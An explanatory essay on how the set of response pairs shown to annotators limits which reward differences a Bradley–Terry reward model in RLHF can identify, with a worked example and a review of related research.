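# How the support of compared responses bounds what reward models can identify

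## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and what it means to identify a reward

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that gives a numerical score to a response y to a prompt x. To fit this function, developers of language models show people two or more responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and look for scores that predict the answers. Then they train the language model to write responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses comparisons because people cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably pick the better of two, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026).

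If no annotator ever compares responses that differ in, say, religious content, no number of labels will show what anyone thinks of it. Economists call this an identification problem. Its severity depends largely on decisions developers make before collecting labels: which responses to generate, which ones to pair, and how to ask the question.

### From prompts to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early account of the full procedure, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors. They collected written demonstrations of a good answer for about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For each prompt in another dataset of 33,000, they had a contractor rank between four and nine responses sampled from their models.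 A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine yields 36.

Next they built the reward model by taking a language model with 6 billion parameters, removing its last layer, and having it output a single number instead of a next word. Training pushed the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one. In the last stage, the imitation-trained model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

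This last stage trains a model called the policy, starting from a model called the reference policy. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference policy, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for responses somewhat like those it was trained on.

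Two terms describe what the annotators get to see. The candidate pool is the set of responses generated for a prompt. The support is the set of response pairs that have a positive chance of being shown to an annotator. Most of the compared responses for InstructGPT came from the imitation-trained models, and a few from later policies. So whatever those models seldom wrote, the contractors seldom compared. (Taken literally, a language model gives almost any string some minute probability, which would make the support nearly everything. With a finite budget a pair that turns up once in a trillion draws might as well be outside it.)

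### The Bradley–Terry model and its ancestry

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, under which y beats y' with probability

s(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The function s is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so if annotators choose y over y' 73% of the time, the rewards differ by about 1. Fitting the model means choosing r to minimize the sum of −log s(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all labelled pairs. This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out.

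The regression is easiest to see when the reward is linear, r = w·φ(x, y), where φ is a vector of features of the response and w is a vector of weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take φ to be the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response together, which has 4,096 coordinates in LLaMA 7B. The reward gap is then w·d, where d = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y') is the feature difference. The features enter the regression only through d.

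The model is much older than its use on chatbots. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each item in a comparison produces a sensation of partly random strength, and that people pick the item with the stronger sensation. He assumed the randomness was normally distributed, which gives a slightly different curve from s. Around the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, working on chess ratings, gave each player a positive strength and let player i beat player j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns Zermelo's formula into the logistic one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and that in practice the normal and logistic versions usually fit data about equally well.

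R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on what else is on offer. If the axiom holds, each option can be assigned a positive number so that people choose it with probability proportional to that number. When there are only two options, this rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

Daniel McFadden brought the idea into economics in the 1970s as the random utility model. A person's utility from an option is v + e, where v is shared by everyone with the same observed characteristics and e is specific to the person. Each person chooses the option with the highest utility. If the e terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve used to model extreme values), the difference between two of them has a logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing an option with shared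 utility v over one with v' is again s(v − v').

McFadden's choice model has the same algebra as Luce's but a different interpretation. According to the Nobel committee's background paper, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychologists took an individual's choice to be random in itself, whereas McFadden took it to be deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst cannot observe. The difference matters for reward models because a choice rate of 73% could mean either that every annotator picks y about three times in four or that 73% of annotators always pick y and the rest never do. Bradley–Terry fits both cases with the same reward gap.

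A choice model can predict an aggregate share almost exactly while getting the tastes behind it wrong, as happened in McFadden's own test case. Before San Francisco's BART rail system opened, his team forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was around 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station.

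### The reward inside direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that, for any reward r, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The second term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only this difference, so β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) can replace the reward in the loss. DPO therefore fits the same kind of score to the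 same kind of choices as a reward model does, and the limits that the support places on a reward model also apply to DPO.

### What unlimited labels would settle

Rawat describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from observationally equivalent alternatives. Two rewards are observationally equivalent when they imply the same choice probabilities for every pair on the support. A feature of the reward is identified if it has the same value under all observationally equivalent rewards. This definition assumes that the choice probabilities on the support are known exactly, as if labels were unlimited.

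Estimation concerns what we can learn from a finite sample. If the true choice rate for a pair is 73%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points with 100 independent labels and about 0.44 with 10,000. Collecting more labels reduces this error but does not solve the identification problem, because a pair outside the support has no labels at either sample size.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry training loss equals a constant plus the average mismatch between the true choice probabilities and the model's, weighted by how often each pair appears. If some reward can reproduce the true probabilities, the best-fitting reward also reproduces them for essentially every pair with positive weight. A pair with zero weight adds nothing to the loss,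 whatever the model predicts for it. With finite data, the paper finds that the speed of learning depends on the margins between responses and on how well the comparisons connect them.

Reward models can score responses that nobody compared, and they often score them sensibly, which is why people fit a function instead of a table of scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a shared reward function allows predictions for prompts and responses that were not in the data. These predictions assume that the same weights on the same features govern the new responses. If that assumption holds, labels on some pairs identify reward gaps for others, and a condition on the rank of the feature differences determines which ones. Where that condition fails, the model still outputs a number, but the number comes from its initialisation and training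 procedure, and a different number would have fitted the choices equally well.

A quantity is point identified when the choice probabilities narrow it to one value, and partially identified when they narrow it to a set of values. Suppose annotators choose y₁ over y₂ 73% of the time, so the reward gap is 1, and nobody compares y₃ with anything. The gap between y₁ and y₃ could then be any number. If we assume that y₃ is at least as good as y₂, perhaps because it is the same text with a factual error corrected, the gap between y₁ and y₃ can be any number up to 1. More labels comparing y₁ with y₂ would make the estimate of that upper bound more accurate but would not narrow the range below it. Rawat concludes that the reward in RLHF is partially identified in general, and that it also depends on how the fitting procedure combines different people's answers.

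### The constant that no comparison reveals

One part of the reward stays open under any support whatever. Take a reward r and add to it an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. For any two responses to that prompt,

[r(x, y) + f(x)] − [r(x, y') + f(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y').

Adding any function f of the prompt to a reward r leaves every choice probability the same, so r and r + f are observationally equivalent. Rawat gives an example in which the owner of a machine with low or high mileage can keep or replace it. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing. Inverting the optimal policy with the DPO formula gives 0.239 and −1.261. Both are too low by 0.761, so the gap between them is still 1.5. At high mileage, both recovered rewards are too high by 0.101, and the gap is still 0.7.

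Raw scores therefore cannot be compared across prompts. If a response to a medical question scores 3 and a response to a request for a poem scores 1, the first is not necessarily better. Developers usually set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

This gap in knowledge is harmless for training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, because the policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it has been given. But if the data don't determine how two responses to the same prompt compare, two observationally equivalent rewards can lead to different behaviour.

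### When annotators want different things

So far we have assumed that all annotators share a single function r. Preference heterogeneity means lasting differences between people in what they prefer, as opposed to random error, where one person answers the same question differently on different days. Agreement rates do not separate the two. The contractors trained by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which could happen if they were careless but had identical preferences, or if they were careful but had different ones.

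The model can include heterogeneity in several ways. Liu and colleagues describe one in which each annotator has a reliability parameter that multiplies the reward gap. If these parameters are positive, some annotators can be noisier than others, but they all still favor the same response in every pair, so the model cannot represent two people with opposite preferences. A mixture model can, because it divides the population into groups, each with its own reward. The overall choice probability is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by group size. In the linear case, the groups differ in their weights w.

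A dataset can lose this kind of disagreement in two ways. First, the compared responses may never differ on the disputed feature. If annotators are divided about religious consolation but see only secular responses, the division affects none of their answers. Second, even when the responses do differ on that feature, opposite preferences can cancel if the developer asks for a choice between two responses and merges the answers without recording who gave them. The totals then look like those of a group that does not care. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) restates a similar result, that pairwise choices alone do not identify the mix of annotator types.

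The two problems need different remedies. When the responses are uniform, someone has to generate different ones. Recording annotators' names or asking for longer rankings will not help, because the responses still lack the relevant contrast. When the question hides a disagreement between annotators, more responses of the same sort will not help unless the developer also changes the question or records who gave each answer.

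A result from InstructGPT shows how easily the first kind of loss can go unnoticed. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group and 72.4% on the training groups. This is decent evidence that the fitted reward was not peculiar to the people who supplied the labels, but weak evidence that people agree. Each group pooled several contractors, so individual differences could average out within it. The test also used the same kinds of response as the training, so disagreement about anything those responses had in common could not lower the score.

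### A running example

A small invented example illustrates these points with numbers. The prompt is "I'm struggling with a loss", and the candidate pool holds five responses, each described by its length, warmth and religious content.

| Response | Length | Warmth | Religious content | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | long, matter-of-fact, secular |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | short, warm, secular |
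| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | long, warm, secular |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | short, warm, with a passing mention of prayer |
| E | 0 | 1 | 2 | short, warm, openly religious throughout |

Each annotator has a linear reward r = w·φ and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. All annotators have the same weights on length and warmth, but half have a weight of +2 on religious content and half have −2. These are strong preferences, since a reward gap of 2 means choosing the higher-reward response 88% of the time. The average weight on religious content is zero, although no annotator is indifferent to it.

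The example is simpler than practice in some respects. It has a few named features, whereas a real reward model works with thousands of unlabelled coordinates. The example's annotators also fall into two equal groups that follow the choice model exactly. Five responses make ten possible pairs, and the support consists of the pairs the developer is willing to show annotators.

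## Working out which reward differences the compared pairs determine

Before collecting any labels, a developer can work out which reward differences a set of comparisons will leave undetermined. This depends only on which pairs annotators will see and what kind of function the developer fits to their choices.

### How uncompared pairs drop out of the loss

Take a single prompt. Let q be the share of all comparisons that go to the pair (y, y'), let p be the true probability that y wins, and let p̂ = s(r(y) − r(y')) be the probability that the fitted reward implies. With unlimited labels, this pair adds

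q · [−p log p̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − p̂)]

to the Bradley–Terry loss. The expression in brackets is a cross-entropy. It splits into the entropy of p, which does not depend on the reward, and the KL divergence between p and p̂. Adding up all the pairs gives

loss(r) = constant + Σ q · KL(p ‖ p̂),

which spells out, for one prompt, the result of Pukdee and colleagues on the Bradley–Terry loss. The divergence is 0 when p̂ equals p and positive otherwise. If the true rate is 73% and the model predicts 50%, for instance, it is 0.11. For an uncompared pair, q is 0 and the term vanishes.

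Finding what the data determine therefore means finding all the rewards that match p on every pair with positive q. This assumes that at least one reward in the chosen class matches. If none does, training finds the closest fit, which also depends on how often each pair appears. The problem has an exact solution for two classes of reward: tables with a separate score for every response, and linear functions of features.

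### A separate score for every response

When the reward model is a table of scores, the comparison graph determines which score gaps can be identified. Its nodes are responses, and its edges are the pairs that annotators compare. If a path connects two responses, the gap between them is the sum of the gaps along the path, and the annotators' choices determine each of those gaps. If no path connects them, they lie in separate components, and adding a constant to every score in one component changes the gap between them without changing the gap in any compared pair.

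Adding numbers to the running example shows this. Let length and warmth each have a weight of 1, and consider for now only the annotators whose weight on religious content is +2. Their rewards are 1 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C, 3 for D and 5 for E. Suppose the developer has them compare the secular responses A, B and C with one another, and the religious responses D and E with each other, but never a secular response with a religious one. They split evenly between A and B, prefer C to either 73% of the time, and prefer E to D 88% of the time. Setting A's score to 0 gives B a score of 0 and C a score of 1. D can have any score c, as long as E has c + 2, and the scores will still reproduce all four choice rates. The scores predict that these annotators will almost always prefer a secular response to a religious one if c is −10, and a religious response to a secular one if c is 10.

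One bridging pair is enough to determine c. If the annotators also compare B with D and choose D 88% of the time, then c must be 2. The table then implies that E would beat C 95% of the time, although nobody compared the two. Any of the six secular–religious pairs would have worked. In general, a graph with K components leaves K − 1 offsets undetermined, besides the constant that no comparison reveals, and K − 1 bridging pairs can determine those offsets.

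Adding up gaps along a path is valid only because the Bradley–Terry model turns each choice rate into a gap on a common scale. As *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out, unlimited labels on every edge of a connected graph determine all the scores in such a model. If we assume only that the choice rates are consistent with an underlying order of the items, then for some graphs even unlimited labels don't determine the rates for uncompared pairs.

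### Ford's condition for finite estimates

With few labels, a bridging pair can fail to give a finite estimate of c. Suppose ten annotators compare B with D. Each picks D with probability 88%, so there is a 28% chance that all ten do. If they do, the likelihood keeps rising as c grows, so no finite value maximises it.

In 1957, Lester Ford gave the condition that rules this out. As stated in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004), it requires that however the items are divided into two groups, some member of the second group beats some member of the first at least once. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, we must be able to follow arrows from any item to any other. When the condition holds, the maximum likelihood estimates exist and are unique up to the usual constant. It fails if a bridge is missing or if one side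 of a bridge always wins. More labels fix only the second problem. With 50 labels on B and D, the chance of a unanimous result falls to about 0.2%.

When the condition fails, some estimates may still be sound. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, sort the pairs by following the arrows:

- If arrows lead both ways between two items, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
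- If they lead only one way, the fitted probability is 1 for the item at the start of the path.
- If they lead neither way, any probability from 0 to 1 fits equally well.

The last case can occur even in a connected graph. If A beats B and C in every label and nobody compares B with C, arrows run from A to B and from A to C, but none runs between B and C. The path from B through A to C then gives no estimate of the reward difference between B and C. A standard graph algorithm can run the whole check in time proportional to the cube of the number of items.

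Preference datasets for language models fall far short of Ford's condition. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) observe in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that such datasets often have only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears in just one pair. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, which had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models. A table of scores works well there. In a typical preference dataset, the graph consists of thousands of isolated pairs, each with a winner that has never lost. The rankings that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT connect all the responses to a prompt, but they also fail the condition, because every arrow in a single ranking points from a higher-ranked response to a lower-ranked one. Reward models therefore have to share parameters between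 responses.

### Weakly connected graphs

Even in a connected graph with plenty of labels, a few gaps can remain poorly estimated. The usual way to measure this uses the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix L built from the shares of comparisons that go to each pair. For any list of scores v,

vᵀLv = Σ q_jk (v_j − v_k)²,

where q_jk is the share for items j and k. The right-hand side is the average squared gap on the compared pairs. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, because equal scores have no gaps. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the lowest value that vᵀLv can reach when the scores average zero and their squares sum to 1. It is 0 if the graph is disconnected, since a whole component can then move without opening a gap on any compared pair, and positive otherwise.

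Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the expected squared error of the maximum likelihood scores is at most a constant times d/(λ₂n), for d items and n comparisons. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the error grows like d²/n. In a "barbell" graph, where annotators compare every pair within each half of the items but only one pair across the halves, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as d³/n.

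The difference arises because few labels in the barbell measure the offset between the two groups. With 20 items in two groups of ten, the barbell has 91 pairs, only one of which, the bridge, connects the groups. If annotators spread 9,100 labels evenly over these pairs, only the 100 labels on the bridge provide evidence about how the groups compare. If they spread the same labels over all 190 possible pairs, about 4,800 would compare items from different groups. A design can also work well with few distinct pairs. A star graph, in which annotators compare every other item with one fixed reference item, has only 19 pairs, but its error is within a constant factor of the complete graph's. Simulations by Shah and colleagues agreed with the theory, with the lowest errors for the complete and star graphs and the highest for the barbell and for a chain of neighbouring pairs.

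### When responses share features

With a linear reward, adding a vector v to the weights w changes the reward gap for a pair by v·d, where d is the pair's feature difference. The weights w and w + v are therefore observationally equivalent exactly when v·d = 0 for every pair on the support. The feature differences of these pairs span the identifiable subspace, whose dimension is the rank of the matrix with those differences as rows. The comparisons identify the gap between any two responses, seen or unseen, whose feature difference lies in this subspace.

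In the running example, four pairs have these differences:

| Pair | Length | Warmth | Religious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C minus A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C minus B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D minus B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If annotators compare only A, B and C, the data contain the first three rows. The first row is the second minus the third, so the rank is 2. The weight on religious content could be −2, 2 or 50 without changing the choice probability for any of these pairs, so the comparisons do not determine the reward gap between B and D. They do determine the gap between any two equally religious responses, including secular ones and ones nobody has written yet, because the unknown weight cancels.

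Adding D against B raises the rank to 3. The like-minded annotators choose D 88% of the time, so the weight is 2. The model then predicts that E would beat B 98% of the time, although E never appeared in a comparison. (Merging the answers of both halves of the population would have given a weight of 0, a problem that extra rows in the matrix do not solve.)

The identifiable subspace need not align with the named features. If annotators compare only A with D, the single row is (−1, 1, 1). The data then identify the weight on warmth plus the weight on religious content minus the weight on length, which is 2 here, but do not determine any of the three weights individually.

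Shared weights can also determine reward differences between clusters that no compared pair connects. According to *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026), a linear reward can be identifiable on a disconnected graph, and the condition for identifiability depends on the features and the graph jointly. In the two clusters from earlier, E minus D is (0, 0, 1), the same as D minus B, so comparing D with E determines the weight on religious content without any secular–religious pair. The offset c, which was free in the table of scores, is then 2.

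That result depends heavily on linearity, which requires the step from no religious content to a passing mention to change the reward by the same amount as the step from a passing mention to an openly religious text. This fails if annotators like a mention of prayer but find a religious text overbearing, so that D's reward is 1 higher than both B's and E's. A linear model fitted only to comparisons of D and E would learn a weight of −1 and predict that D beats B 27% of the time, when the true rate is 73%. A bridging pair would expose the error, but a developer relying on the rank condition would have no reason to include one.

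### Nearly collinear features

Rank is an all-or-nothing measure, and real datasets seldom lack full rank. Tens of thousands of prompts supply more than enough pairs to span even the 4,096 coordinates of a language model's internal representation. The more common problem is that the compared responses vary only slightly in some direction, or vary in it only when something else varies too.

Suppose religious responses in the candidate pool are nearly always warmer, so the differences in religious content and in warmth correlate at 0.95 across pairs. The variance of each estimated weight is then about 10 times what it would be with no correlation, since 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10. With 1,000 labels on roughly even choices, and feature differences that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error on each weight rises from 0.06 to 0.20. Restoring the original precision would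 take about 10 times as many labels. At a correlation of 0.99 the factor is about 50, and at 1 the rank drops and no number of labels can separate the two weights.

When warmth and religious content rise together, predictions depend on the sum of their weights, which the data determine well. The variance of the estimated difference between the weights is 39 times that of their sum. A model could therefore assign religious content some of the weight that belongs to warmth and still predict nearly every choice in a test set drawn from the same pool. It would go wrong on a cold religious response or a warm secular one. Developers can reduce the correlation by choosing pairs that improve the information matrix, provided the pool contains responses that have one feature without the other.

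### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues note that the mathematics does not require this, and they tested comparisons between responses to different prompts.

In graph terms, a comparison between responses to different prompts joins two components that were separate. This mostly determines the offset between the prompts, which a policy does not need. It can help more when the responses to a single prompt form two unconnected clusters, because a response to another prompt may connect them. The benefit is larger in feature terms. If every response to a prompt about grief is secular, same-prompt pairs contain no difference in religious content, but a comparison with a response to a prompt about Easter does. Because the weight on religious content is shared across prompts, what annotators prefer in that comparison also informs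 the reward for responses to the prompt about grief.

To test the idea, Sun and colleagues used six language models to write responses to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They used an existing "golden" reward model instead of human annotators to supply 40,000 labels. They then had each trained reward model pick the best of 500 responses to a test prompt, and scored the pick with the golden model. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

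Two further experiments suggest that cross-prompt pairs may help by adding variation. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten responses and ranked them with the golden model. When they built each pair from the two middle-ranked responses, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt training improved the results substantially. When they paired the best response with the worst, most of that advantage disappeared. Randomly drawn pairs had score gaps much like those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary data may also lack variety. However, score gaps are only a rough proxy for feature differences, since two very different responses can receive the same score.

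It is harder to judge whether the gain would hold with human annotators. A golden reward model scores every response on one numerical scale, so it can compare any two. Its offsets between prompts may be arbitrary, though, if its developers trained it on same-prompt pairs in the usual way. A person asked whether a condolence message is better than a piece of code may have no stable basis for an answer, or may react to the prompts rather than the responses. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their choices give no basis for ranking a poem against a piece of code. Cross-prompt labels would provide that basis only if the annotators applied a common standard.

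### One measure for both cases

Pukdee and colleagues combine the graph and feature cases in a single number, which they call the connectivity degree. Let H be the class of rewards under consideration, and let Q be the distribution of responses on which the reward model will have to perform. The connectivity degree is the smallest value, over all pairs of different rewards f and g in H, of

Two reward functions f and g can be compared by dividing the average squared difference between the gaps they assign to the compared pairs by the variance of f − g over responses drawn from Q to the same prompt.

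The numerator is small when the comparisons barely distinguish f from g. The denominator is large when f and g rank the test responses very differently. A ratio near 0 means two rewards in the class could fit the comparisons almost equally well and still disagree on the test responses. The paper's bound on the squared error in predicted gaps is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree.

For a table of m scores and a uniform Q, the connectivity degree equals m times λ₂ of the Laplacian. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ddᵀ over compared pairs, after rescaling by how much each feature varies under Q. It is 0 exactly when the comparisons miss a direction in which the test responses vary. Applied to the running example, with all five responses equally common under Q, the definition gives these values:

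| What annotators compare | Separate score per response | Linear in three features |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C with one another | 0 | 0 |
| The same pairs, and D with E | 0 | 0.36 |
| The same four pairs, and B with D in 1% of comparisons | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| The same five pairs, equally often | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| All ten pairs, equally often | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the comparison graph is disconnected, but a linear reward can still determine reward differences between its components, unlike a tabular reward. In the third row, compared pairs connect the components, but these pairs have so few labels that the tabular reward gains little from them.

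The definition also applies to neural networks, but the value then has to be found by numerical search. Pukdee and colleagues tried this on synthetic data, using 16 random vectors as both prompts and responses and a two-layer network as the true reward. They varied how they sampled the losing responses, from "easy" ones with low true rewards, through a uniform mix, to "hard" ones with high true rewards. The losers' distribution determined the winners', so at either extreme both responses in a pair came mostly from the same few items. Connectivity was low at both extremes, and so was accuracy across all pairs.

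Low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy in this experiment, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. The researchers explain this asymmetry by noting that connectivity is a worst-case measure. Low connectivity means that at least one reward in the class would be hard to learn, but that reward may not be the true one.

Accuracy also depends on margins, the true reward gaps between responses. In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the true reward by different factors and optimised the sampling to raise connectivity. Connectivity rose in every case, but accuracy improved only when the margins were large. When two responses are nearly tied, even a small error in the estimated gap can reverse their order, and higher connectivity cannot make up for that.

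These experiments involved no people or text, and the fitted network had the same architecture as the one that generated the reward, which is the most favourable case. The connectivity degree is also uncertain, because the search for it trains two networks to agree on the compared pairs while disagreeing elsewhere, and stopping early makes the reported value too high. A value close to 0 is good reason to doubt that the comparisons identify the reward, but a value well above 0 does not prove that they do.

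### Why generalisation does not settle the matter

Modern reward models are neural networks built on pretrained language models, and they score unseen responses sensibly even though nobody checks rank before training them. This doesn't explain where the sensible scores come from, so it doesn't show that we can ignore which reward differences the compared pairs determine.

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) represents responses as a graph with two kinds of edge. Preference edges come from human comparisons. Inductive bias edges join responses whose rewards tend to move together across the functions the network could represent, for example because the pretrained model represents their meanings similarly. A reward model can infer the reward of an uncompared response through a path that mixes the two. The inductive bias edges exist before anyone labels any data,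 so any conclusion that needs them depends partly on pretraining.

Several experiments indicate that changing the pretrained model while keeping the labels fixed can considerably change the score of an uncompared response, so the labels alone do not determine that score. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports on 25 reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Models pretrained from different random seeds agreed substantially less than models that shared a pretraining seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open-weight language models, differed systematically in the values their scores favoured. These differences matched differences between the underlying language models, and they persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models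 and controlled the source and quantity of preference data.

Reward models can disagree even when they start from the same model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from the same Gemma model on the same preference data and scored responses from a standard benchmark. The variance of the scores across models averaged more than 4 (a standard deviation of about 2), and the models differed by more than constant offsets. Some of that spread could be ordinary training noise on pairs the data do cover, so it is weaker evidence about identification than the experiments that changed the pretraining.

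A more flexible reward function is also harder to identify. The connectivity degree is a minimum over pairs of rewards in the class, so enlarging the class can only lower it or leave it unchanged. In the table above, four pairs are enough to identify a linear reward but not one that can give each response any score. A network that can represent every linear reward and many others has at least as many ways to fit the same choices as a linear model does. The training procedure narrows the network's predictions by tending to favor some of those fits over others.

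That tendency may be a good guide, because pretrained models have learned from a lot of text about what people like. In the running example, though, a reward model that has seen comparisons only among A, B and C might give E a high score because condolence messages often mention faith, or a low one because the prompt did not ask for religion. Neither score would reflect any annotator's opinion of religious consolation. If the score is high, training will still move the policy towards responses like E.

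## Separating what the comparisons show from what the choice model assumes

In the running example, like-minded annotators choose D over B 88% of the time, and the fitted reward puts D ahead by 2. That gap depends on the logistic curve, which converts choice rates into reward gaps. A different curve would fit the same 88% with a different gap, so the reward rests partly on an assumption even for pairs that annotators compared.

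*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents the general form of the choice model, in which y beats y' with probability F(r(x, y) − r(x, y')). The link function F can be any increasing curve between 0 and 1 with F(t) = 1 − F(−t), such as the logistic or normal CDF.

Switching from the logistic to the normal curve mostly rescales the reward gaps between responses. A choice rate of 73% means a gap of 1 on the logistic curve and 0.62 on the normal one, and a rate of 88% means gaps of 2 and 1.18. But the ratio between the two gaps also changes, from 2 to 1.91, and such differences can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose annotators choose P over Q 95% of the time, R over T 80% of the time and T over Q 80% of the time, and nobody compares P with R. On the logistic curve, P is 2.94 above Q and R is 2.77 above Q, so P ranks higher. On the normal curve, those gaps are 1.64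 and 1.68, so R ranks higher.

An even split implies equal rewards on every such curve, because F(0) is always 1/2. A majority likewise shows which response has the higher reward. Learning the size of the reward gap requires a further assumption or more varied data.

### When one unknown curve governs every pair

If a single increasing curve of unknown shape applies to all pairs, the choice rates still rank the reward gaps. D's lead over B is larger than C's, because 88% is more than 73%. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that sufficiently varied responses also determine the gaps up to a single multiplier.

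If two rewards both fit the choice rates, some increasing function m converts the gaps of one into the gaps of the other. For any three responses, the gap between the first and third is the gap between the first and second, u, plus the gap between the second and third, v. This holds for both rewards, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If u and v can take a continuous range of values, m must multiply by a constant. The proof therefore needs sets of three responses whose gaps cover such a range, with all three pairs in each set on the support. The five responses in the running example have only a few gaps, so they do not meet this condition.

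An unknown multiplier of the reward does little harm. Doubling the reward has the same effect on training as halving β. Kallus points out that a developer who fixes the permitted KL divergence gets the same policy whatever the multiplier is.

Assuming the wrong curve can do more harm. Kallus simulated choices from a logistic curve that he gradually flattened around zero, trained policies on 1,000 comparisons at a time, and compared their reward at the same KL divergence. DPO did well when the curve was logistic and got worse as the curve flattened. One of the methods that estimate the curve from the data did best at every setting. In a small test with Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight language model, DPO also did worse as the curve moved away from the logistic. Both experiments used simulated choices, so they don't measure how far human choices depart from the logistic curve.

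### The maximum score estimator

A common curve is itself a strong assumption. For example, annotators may be more consistent when they compare short responses than long ones, which would make the curve steeper for some pairs than for others. Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, introduced in 1975, allows for this. It assumes only that the noise in each comparison has a median of zero. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) explains that the response with the higher reward then wins a majority in every pair. The estimator chooses the weights w that predict as many labels as possible from the sign of w·d alone.

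In exchange for this robustness, the method identifies the weights only up to scale and shows only whether a choice probability is above or below one half, according to *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013). Its error also shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels instead of the square root, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels instead of four.

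In the running example, suppose the like-minded annotators compare all ten pairs and supply unlimited labels. With the weight on length set to 1, the even split between A and B implies that the weight on warmth is also 1. The majority for D over C shows that the weight on religious content is greater than 1, and the remaining pairs add nothing. The true weight on religious content is 2, but the comparisons are also consistent with 1.1 or 50. *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2023) notes that point identification generally fails when features take only a few values, as they do here.

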